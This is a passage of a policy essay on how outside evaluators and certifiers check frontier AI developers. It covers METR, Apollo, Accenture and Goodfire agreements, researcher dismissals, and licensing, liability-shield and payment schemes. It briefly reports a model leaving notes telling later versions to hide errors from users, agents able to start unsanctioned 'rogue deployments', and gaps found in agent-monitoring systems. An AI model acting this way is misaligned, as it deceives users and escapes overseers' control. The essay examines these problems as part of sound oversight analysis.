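METR is the only evaluator at the highest level. Under an agreement announced on 15 October, six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. The agreement bars them from seeing customer data, legally privileged information or the details of how Anthropic designs its models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's employees can share other information with the METR team as freely as with a colleague who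 works on the same risks.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. This matters because a company with a veto could allow only favourable reviews to be published, like an investment seller who publishes only the good ratings. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Anthropic did not offer these terms at first. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaking trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly and be open about redactions. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. So a respected evaluator has some bargaining power, at least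 while a company wants to be seen working with it.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Until then, readers can't know whether SecureBio would have published something different if it hadn't needed approval.

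### Accenture as an evaluator

Anthropic also announced a partnership in September with Accenture, a large consulting company. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as Anthropic intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

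Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic believes governments or a common pool should eventually fund the work, and it plans to try different arrangements in the meantime. Accenture can also evaluate other developers, and Anthropic can hire other evaluators.

The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude to help other companies use it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

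These ties fit badly with Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, including financial independence from the company they examine. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it also earns money by helping its customers adopt Claude, and a damaging report could put those customers off. Even if Faculty's engineers are honest, as most of TÜV SÜD's probably were, they may find it awkward to publish bad news about a product their colleagues sell.

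Accenture knows how ordinary businesses use AI, and it has far more people than any nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic could use it for large amounts of routine testing and leave the most sensitive judgements to organisations that don't sell Claude.

### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, each with its own subject:

- **Apollo Research** is examining four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers.
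- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- **Transluce** is looking for gaps in the tests that OpenAI itself uses to judge its models' behaviour after training.
- **Goodfire** is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

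Goodfire is the least like an auditor. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire isn't desperate to please OpenAI, but an evaluator is in an awkward position when its client might buy it.

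Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They will see relevant code, training data and records of training runs, and can question versions of a model saved partway through its training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had already begun, while still in training, to leave notes advising later versions to hide errors from users.

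Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may hold back information for technical, security or commercial reasons, and may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not hold back information or remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, but a reader might still learn that Apollo had found a serious problem without being able to judge how strong the evidence was.

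The rule for information from employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. If the test records show that the test wasn't run, Apollo can report that. If the records are too incomplete to show this, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

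An employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, which is a fair reason for such a rule. But a requirement to seek and print OpenAI's comment would also have dealt with that problem.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Altman had promised "employee-like access". OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx argues that interviews are valuable because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss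 their work.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to meet other employees and have a process for getting OpenAI to confirm what they hear informally. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and connects them to the White House accord's promise of an outside check.

The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but they do not match what Altman promised. An ordinary employee can have lunch with a colleague and ask what went wrong last week without the company's approval. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and picked credible evaluators. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge. If later phases give evaluators access to the staff and the messages, OpenAI will have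 kept the pledge, but late.

The main embedded arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR, from donations | Anthropic | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| What may it see? | About what Anthropic's risk teams see | Less than METR for now | Material on four agreed claims, and approved staff |
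| What may it publish? | Findings without a veto, after narrow redactions | Less than METR for now | Conclusions, but OpenAI may remove evidence |
| Who can end it? | Anthropic can withdraw access | Anthropic can stop paying | The pilot lasts four months unless OpenAI extends it |

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives an evaluator the most freedom, but it shares the weakness in the last row of the table. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The embarrassment of doing so protects METR to some extent, but a company could also let an agreement lapse quietly or choose a more agreeable evaluator for its next model.

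### The three dismissals

Access to employees does little to help evaluators if the employees are afraid to talk. On 9 October, five weeks before it announced the four agreements, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why they were fired.

OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

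The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon.

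Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company must be able to punish employees who leak secrets, including safety researchers. But whichever account is right, an engineer who has seen a colleague lose a job after dealing with METR may decide to say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could make this less likely by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

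### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta have given outside evaluators access on a smaller scale. In February and March 2026, both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside the companies might get out of control. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's account of the terms. METR tested internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and reviewed unpublished evidence. It then gave each company a private report. The company decided which unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version.

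METR found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies withheld anything important to its conclusions. The pilot shows that four competitors can accept the same evaluator on the same terms.

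xAI was not among the four. Like Google and Meta, it has signed the White House accord, but none of the three appears to have announced an embedded team like those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Who pays the evaluators?

METR's funding policy is stricter than an ordinary auditor's. METR relies on donations, names many of its donors and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. The main exception is that the companies give it significant free access to their models, which is worth money and which METR needs for its research as well as its evaluations.

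Evaluators that refuse fees avoid the temptation that compromised the credit rating agencies, but they can still depend on a company for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described what evaluators had told her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

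An evaluator that cared only about safety might still soften its report to keep its access to the company. Suppose it expects to find three serious faults next year if the company lets it return, and thinks that blunt wording in this year's report would raise its chance of being excluded from 5% to 25%. Blunt wording would then reduce the number of serious faults it expects to find next year by 3 × 0.20, or 0.6. But if every evaluator softened its reports, the public would never read a blunt one, and the companies would have less reason to fix what the evaluators found.

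METR's record suggests that it has not softened its reports much. It publicly reported that Anthropic's argument about automated research was inadequate, and Anthropic later gave it more access. METR's *Updates* page also lists a pair of three-week exercises in which it found new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

The evaluators still have far less money than the developers. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which is a lot for a nonprofit with about 25 technical staff. But Avasant's *Anthropic Gains Enterprise Momentum Through Expanding Partner Engagements* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in 2026, and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that OpenAI raised $110 billion. METR's commitments were about a tenth of 1% of Anthropic's round and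 well below the $200 million a year that Anthropic plans to invest in evaluation with Accenture. An evaluator that accepts a developer's money may therefore be able to grow much faster than one that refuses it.

Size limits what an evaluator can check. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. They would receive as many documents as employees do and also have to design their own tests, so they would leave a lot unread. Krell contrasts this with the large, rotating teams that examine big banks. The six could still examine a few questions well, which is what Apollo and METR have mostly agreed to do, but the public may mistake a review of one training run for a review of the whole company.

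### Friends and shared beliefs

Evaluators may also be too close socially to the companies they evaluate. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges believes METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under that standard.

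METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but it doesn't remove the problem, because people find it hard to write that a friend has been careless. Friendship can also help an evaluator, since a developer's staff may confide in someone they trust. An evaluator could keep some of that benefit by having the researchers who have these friendships gather information and having their colleagues write the verdict.

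Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, argues more broadly in a post on X that evaluators, safety groups and Anthropic form an "ideological monoculture" in which warnings about AI attract donations and also advertise Anthropic's models. He says that much of the funding depends on Good Ventures, a foundation that holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock, and that METR is therefore on Anthropic's payroll.

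METR's funding policy contradicts the claim about the payroll. METR also doesn't name Good Ventures among its donors, although its list is incomplete. The indirect charge is harder to dismiss, since a donor with a large stake in a developer might prefer evaluators who don't threaten it. METR could answer this charge by publishing every large donor's holdings in AI companies.

Shared beliefs probably affect which questions evaluators ask more than how strictly they answer them. An evaluator who thinks AI could escape human control has good reason to report signs of it. But METR's stated purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and all four of OpenAI's agreements concern how models behave or how the company monitors them. None concentrates, for example, on whether a model's advice harms its users or whether the company's managers would listen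 to a warning. By choosing the evaluators, developers also choose which dangers receive the most attention.

Bringing in people from other backgrounds would help, but few experts understand frontier models and have no friends at the companies. Accenture is outside these social circles but has much stronger commercial ties. For now, a developer can more easily find an evaluator with either social or commercial ties to it than one with neither.

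### Why keep the evidence secret?

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help people misuse its models and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power it uses and how it trains them. It offers evaluators deep access so that they can draw conclusions on the public's behalf.

A METR report published on 5 November tested this approach. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The project was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though with great uncertainty. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly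 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

METR published that criticism while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The timing is good evidence that Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions, although investors may like to hear that a company is moving fast. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust METR's judgement more than it should.

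Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risk that worried METR. This is a serious argument, because the best evidence that a technique is dangerous may be a description of how it works, but it also suits Anthropic, since the same secrecy protects its lead.

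Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gives the main reply in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that the field can't develop good standards if everyone has to rely on judgements whose evidence they can't see. When accountants audit a company, they apply rules that the profession has already agreed, so a reader can learn something from the verdict alone. AI researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and developers don't make standard claims that an evaluator could confirm or reject.

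Some compromises would reveal more without publishing dangerous details. METR has reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report and published its assessment of the company's redactions, so readers could at least learn whether an outsider found them reasonable. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to go further and give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, with each group having full control over what it writes. If two groups saw the same secret evidence and reached different conclusions, the public would know that the question was still open.

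Each additional team could also leak secrets. If every evaluator had a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, five would have almost a 10% chance of at least one such leak. METR (2026) disclosed two near misses. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. A developer could reasonably ask any evaluator to meet a high security standard before sharing training secrets with it, provided that the standard is public and the developer applies it equally to its critics.

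## Could licensing and new payment rules keep certifiers neutral?

METR can evaluate Anthropic from the inside only as long as Anthropic allows it. A law could take that decision away from the company by specifying who may certify AI developers, who assigns the certifiers and who pays them. Several states and members of Congress have drafted such laws, and most of their bills are based on one academic proposal.

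### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, divide regulation into two jobs. A government decides what results companies must achieve, and private bodies work out how to achieve them. (Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when they first circulated the idea in 2019, and later co-founded Anthropic, which such a law would cover.) The scheme has five steps:

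1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private bodies earn a licence by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Every company must hire a licensed body, but it can choose which one and can switch.
4. That body writes detailed rules, monitors the company and may fine it.
5. The government audits the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of any body whose clients fall short.

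The certifiers compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they can't compete by being lenient, because they all have to deliver the same outcome.

The best case for the scheme is that it would attract money and talent that governments can't. Clark and Hadfield imagine OpenAI's own safety team leaving to form a start-up that sells testing tools to the whole industry. A government that would otherwise supervise 1,000 companies could concentrate on 5 or 10 certifiers, and those certifiers would have a reason to report rivals that cheated. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), a later version of the proposal, adds a democratic argument. Engineers on a standards committee are well placed to stop boilers exploding, but they have no special authority to decide what counts as discrimination. Under a regulatory market, elected governments would decide such questions.

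A similar market already exists for medical devices. A manufacturer can pay one private auditor for a report that regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept. Officials watch some of the auditors at work. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Companies will evidently use such a market, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say how well it worked.

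The proposal is most convincing where a government can count failures. Cars crash often enough for an official to compare one certifier's clients with another's. Hadfield and Clark also describe a Chinese standard that requires an AI model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A 95% refusal rate may be good enough for offensive content, but a model that answered 1 in 20 requests for help with a biological weapon would be extremely dangerous.

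For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark therefore replace the number with a principle. A certifier's tests must justify "high confidence" that attackers could not use a model to get better at making certain toxins. A group of experts appointed by the government would decide what "high confidence" means and keep re-evaluating the certifiers. This is sensible, but the government would then be judging the quality of the certifiers' tests instead of measuring an outcome.

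### Who checks the checkers?

Weil objects that this brings back the problem the market was meant to solve. To catch lenient certifiers, a government needs officials who can challenge certifiers' technical judgements and resist pressure from powerful companies. A government with such officials would have much less reason to hire private certifiers. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that the expert group would have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the certifiers' work.

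One answer is that checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer people than doing all of it. That is a good answer when 10 certifiers cover 1,000 companies, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a government might have to supervise about as many certifiers as developers. Clark and Hadfield concede that a competitive market would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were developing a particular kind of AI.

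With so few certifiers, the government might also be unable to do without any one of them. Clark and Hadfield draw this lesson from the credit rating agencies. American regulators had written the approved agencies' ratings into so many financial rules that a threat to withdraw approval was hardly believable. A 2006 law forbade the securities regulator from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. After errors damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. So a licence disciplines a certifier only if the government is allowed to examine its work and could manage without that certifier.

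Scholl thinks competition itself is the problem. Certifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and price. Assigning them to developers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but it would also remove the reward for inventing better tests, which was the reason for having a market. This objection to random assignment is fair, but it is weaker if an administrator gives more work to the certifiers that do it best.

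### Certification in exchange for a liability shield

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes optional certification for AI developers. Victims could not sue a certified developer for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The certifier would audit the developer every year and could withdraw this protection. A government commission would license several competing certifiers and could withdraw their licences.

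Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when the paper appeared, argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses. Ball points out that nobody sues an electricity company because a criminal used its power. Ball also objects that only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, and that judges and juries without expertise would end up writing the first safety standards for AI. Fathom has since turned the paper's proposal into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the reward for verification as a trusted signal and "legal clarity".

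The shield would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI could still have faced a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in.

Weil's main complaint is that a shield replaces a broad incentive with a narrow one. A developer that victims can sue has a reason to take any precaution that is worth the money, whereas a shielded developer has a reason to do only what earns the shield. The hypothetical firm shows how much this matters for a catastrophe. Suppose the danger is that a customer will misuse its product, and that lawsuits are the only way a disaster would cost the firm money:

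- **Without the shield**, the firm has an expected loss of $100 million a year. It would pay up to $50 million for a precaution that halves the risk.
- **With the shield**, the firm loses nothing in a disaster, so it would pay nothing for a precaution that the certifier did not demand.
- **To get the shield**, the firm would pay up to $100 million a year, because that is the loss it would avoid.

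A strict certifier could therefore get the firm to spend $80 million on halving the risk, which the firm would refuse to do under liability alone. A lax certifier would make the firm less careful than before. No certifier in an optional scheme could get the firm to buy the $200 million precaution, though it is worth $500 million a year to society, because the firm would rather go without the shield. If the firm did take the shield, the victims of a disaster would lose their claim to its $100 billion.

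Ball suggests that legislators could limit the shield to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million of damage. Victims of a catastrophe could still sue. But developers would gain less from certification, because it would no longer protect them from liability for a catastrophe.

Ball would discourage developers from picking the most lenient certifier by removing the shields of all a certifier's clients if the commission revokes its licence. Each client then has a reason to avoid a certifier that is careless with the others, but this reason is weak when disasters are rare. Suppose a developer would lose $500 million if its shield disappeared, and its certifier has four other clients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of a disaster that exposes the certifier's carelessness. The expected cost of choosing that certifier is only about $2 million a year, and a lenient certifier could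 easily save the developer more than that.

Thomas points out that the threat is even weaker for a certifier that specialises in a small niche, because its few members put little pressure on one another. The threat may also be weak if one certifier covers most of the industry, because a commission might hesitate to revoke a licence when doing so would strip nearly every developer of protection at once.

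### Paying certifiers for what they catch

A government could also pay the certifiers itself. The obvious way is to reward them for every unsafe company they catch, but Bova and colleagues find that this fails. Their model adds certifiers to the AI race, in which companies that skip precautions move faster:

1. A certifier decides whether to invest in careful testing. A careful certifier spends 1 unit more than a lax one. It catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax certifier never does.
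2. The companies see which kind of certifier they have, and then decide whether to take precautions.
3. Any company that the certifier catches has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company.
4. The government pays the certifier.

Careful certifiers deter companies in this model. In the earlier race, a team that skipped precautions against a safe rival earned 60 points instead of 50. With a careful certifier, skipping precautions earns only about 44 on average. The team escapes detection 40% of the time and earns the full 60 points, which contributes 24. The other 60% of the time it has to slow down but still has a one in three chance of winning 100 points, which contributes 20. Since 44 is less than 50, the team now prefers to be safe. The remaining problem is to make careful testing profitable for certifiers.

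Bova and colleagues compare two ways of doing that. A "bounty" pays the certifier only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every certifier, but the government takes it back if the certifier misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, the certifiers' profits are:

| How the companies behave | Bounty, careful certifier | Bounty, lax certifier | Vigilant payment, careful certifier | Vigilant payment, lax certifier |
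|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the certifier is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most, because companies can see how good their certifier is. If the certifier invests in careful testing, the companies behave, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty, however large the bounty is. It then stops testing carefully, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Under the vigilant payment, a certifier is paid for keeping the companies safe and has to return the money if it was lax.

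Bounties also tempt certifiers to exaggerate or invent violations. A rating system that credited certifiers for each violation they reported would have the same effect as a bounty if good ratings brought in work.

The vigilant payment does not keep every certifier careful. In the top row, where companies are safe whatever happens, a lax certifier earns more than a careful one. In the simulations, some certifiers therefore became lax once the companies were reliably safe, and some companies then became unsafe again.

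To make careful testing worthwhile when companies respond to it, the payment has to satisfy:

payment > extra cost of careful testing ÷ (1 − p²)

Here p is the chance that a lax certifier catches an unsafe company. It is squared because the certifier watches two competing companies and must catch both to keep its money. If p is zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost. If p is 50%, the payment must be at least a third larger than that cost, because a lax certifier will sometimes keep its money by luck.

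All this assumes that the government finds out about every miss. If it finds out only some of the time, and a lax certifier catches nobody, the condition becomes:

payment > extra cost of careful testing ÷ chance that the government discovers a miss

Suppose careful testing costs $5 million more than lax testing. If the government discovers every miss, a payment just above $5 million is enough. If it discovers one miss in ten, the certifier must stand to lose more than $50 million. If only a catastrophe would reveal the miss, and the chance of one is 1 in 1,000, the certifier must stand to lose more than $5 billion. The vigilant payment can't work for a rare catastrophe unless somebody looks for unsafe conduct beforehand. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently. Their model leaves out regulatory capture, although they warn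 that a company's rewards for a favourable verdict might exceed anything the government pays.

They find that a government inspector with the same 60% detection rate would reduce risk more than the market does, because the inspector would never become lax. They still prefer the market, because the inspector would also slow companies down when the risk was worth taking. But that drawback matters less when an accident would do great harm to outsiders, as a catastrophe would.

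### What the American laws require

By the end of 2026 four states had passed laws on AI certifiers, and Congress was considering a stricter bill. Virginia's law only commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful. The other measures compare as follows:

| Law or bill | What it requires | Who selects and pays the certifier? | What certification earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | IVOs must earn a state designation by 2028. No company has to use one. | A company that wants a check | The word of a state-designated certifier |
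| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029. | No new rule | Nothing beyond the audit itself |
| Connecticut pilot | The state may approve up to five IVOs. Companies volunteer. | The company | Evidence that can help the company in court, but no complete shield |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers need an independent audit every year from 2028. | The developer, but payment may not depend on the result | Compliance with the law |
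| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | The largest frontier developers need an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months. | The developer | Compliance with the law |

An earlier version of California's SB 813 offered developers a shield from lawsuits. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed for that session, but the legislature passed an altered version in September. Kalkar and colleagues write that the law calls for certifiers to demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, and they list no liability shield among its provisions.

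California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are instead disclosure laws. They require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire a certifier. Outsiders can use the published framework to judge a developer, but they have to take much of it on trust.

California and Connecticut approve certifiers but don't require developers to use them, so the developers that volunteer are likely to be those that expect to pass or want the benefit in court. Illinois makes audits compulsory and requires auditors to be competent and financially independent, but names no authority to approve them. The FRONTIER Act would combine a compulsory check with a licence. Even then, a developer might release three models between assessments, since Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months.

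None of these measures stops a developer from choosing the certifier it expects to be most lenient. An article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by comparing it to financial auditing, in which auditors, rather than the companies themselves, decide whether a company's accounts deserve a clean report. But companies still hire and pay their auditors, and critics of the bill want to change that part of the arrangement.

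The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden some state AI laws and given IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Immunity might persuade cautious organisations to become certifiers, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could ruin them, but it would also remove one of the few penalties for careless work. Credit rating agencies had similar protection before 2008, and Clark and Hadfield count it among the reasons nobody held the agencies to account.

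### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues would stop developers from choosing or paying their certifiers directly. (All four of them belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have an interest in seeing evaluation well funded.) Their plan works as follows:

1. **Fees.** A law makes companies pay into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much work their systems will need.
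2. **Approval.** An oversight body decides which certifiers are qualified, and for what kind of work.
3. **Assignment.** A separately governed administrator chooses the certifier for each job. Certifiers submit plans, and the administrator compares prices only among the plans that are technically good enough. The company can object that a certifier has a conflict of interest or lacks a skill, but it can't pick a replacement.
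4. **Payment.** The administrator pays as the certifier completes agreed stages of the work. The certifier earns the same whether it finds many faults or none.
5. **Re-checks.** The oversight body examines a random selection of finished jobs, along with some of the most important ones and any that attract a credible complaint. A certifier must redo weak work at its own expense. After serious failures it gets no new assignments and may lose its approval.

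Parts of this already exist in other industries. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials. Public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. Meta put an initial $130 million in a trust to fund the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts, but that board still depends on Meta to top up the money, a weakness that a compulsory fee avoids.

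The plan largely answers Scholl's objection to random assignment. Certifiers would still compete, but for the administrator's approval instead of the developer's, and past re-checks would influence who got the next job. The plan also avoids the bounty problem, because certifiers would earn nothing extra for finding more faults.

Re-checks would also provide some of the detection that the vigilant payment depends on. If the oversight body examined 20% of jobs and recognised poor work half the time, it would catch a tenth of the poor work. A certifier that saved $5 million by being lax would then be deterred only if it stood to lose more than $50 million. One assignment would rarely be worth that much, but a certifier expecting $10 million of profit a year for the next decade would lose about $100 million if it lost its approval. The re-checkers would still have to recognise poor work, which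 is harder for a rare catastrophe than it was for pollution in Gujarat.

Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid certifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Strausz worried that such bans weaken an auditor's incentive to stay honest by reducing the future profits it would risk by cheating. That matters less here, because the certifier's future work would come from the administrator. The ban would probably rule out an arrangement like Goodfire's, in which the evaluator helps OpenAI fix the problems it finds. It might not cover Accenture, whose conflict comes mainly from helping other businesses use Claude. To do so, the rule would have to include any business that depends on the developer's success.

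A developer could still obstruct a certifier by withholding information. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting a neutral arbitrator make binding decisions about access, and letting certifiers report that the evidence was insufficient. Their proposal goes well beyond the current agreements, under which OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo may interview.

The plan's greatest weakness is that the oversight body, the administrator and the organisations that would test certifiers' skills and methods either do not exist or have no authority over AI. There are few qualified evaluators, so the administrator might have few to choose from. The administrator would also be the obvious target for any developer that wanted a more lenient certifier, which is why Kalkar and colleagues would exclude companies and certifiers from governing it. A new payment system would not address friendships and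 shared beliefs either. Kalkar and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how to identify and prevent political and ideological conflicts of interest.

### An industry body with a government supervisor

Thomas would give the job to the developers, under supervision. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that regulates American stockbrokers. More than 3,000 firms belong to it because they must join to trade securities for the public. Their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes binding rules, inspects its members and can fine or permanently ban them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can reject its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

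For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and make every large developer join the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing research body. Each developer would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set level in a test for biological risk must submit the results of further tests before releasing it. If the developer releases the model without doing so, the forum can suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency can step in if the forum does nothing.

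The forum could act much faster than a legislature. At FINRA, minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes often take a few months. The forum could also pay market wages, and a law could let competitors agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law.

Compulsory membership deals with two problems that certifiers alone can't solve. A developer can't shop around if there is only one body, and it loses less by being careful if its American rivals have to be equally careful. The nuclear industry has this arrangement informally, with INPO inspecting plants and the NRC able to close them, and Thomas would write it into law.

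FINRA's record is mixed. It failed to stop Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous fraud from inside the industry, and it set up a whistleblower office only afterwards. Thomas argues that a handful of AI developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. But they would also be much more powerful members. A forum with a dozen members could not easily ban one of the largest, and it would depend on that member for expertise and a large share of its fees.

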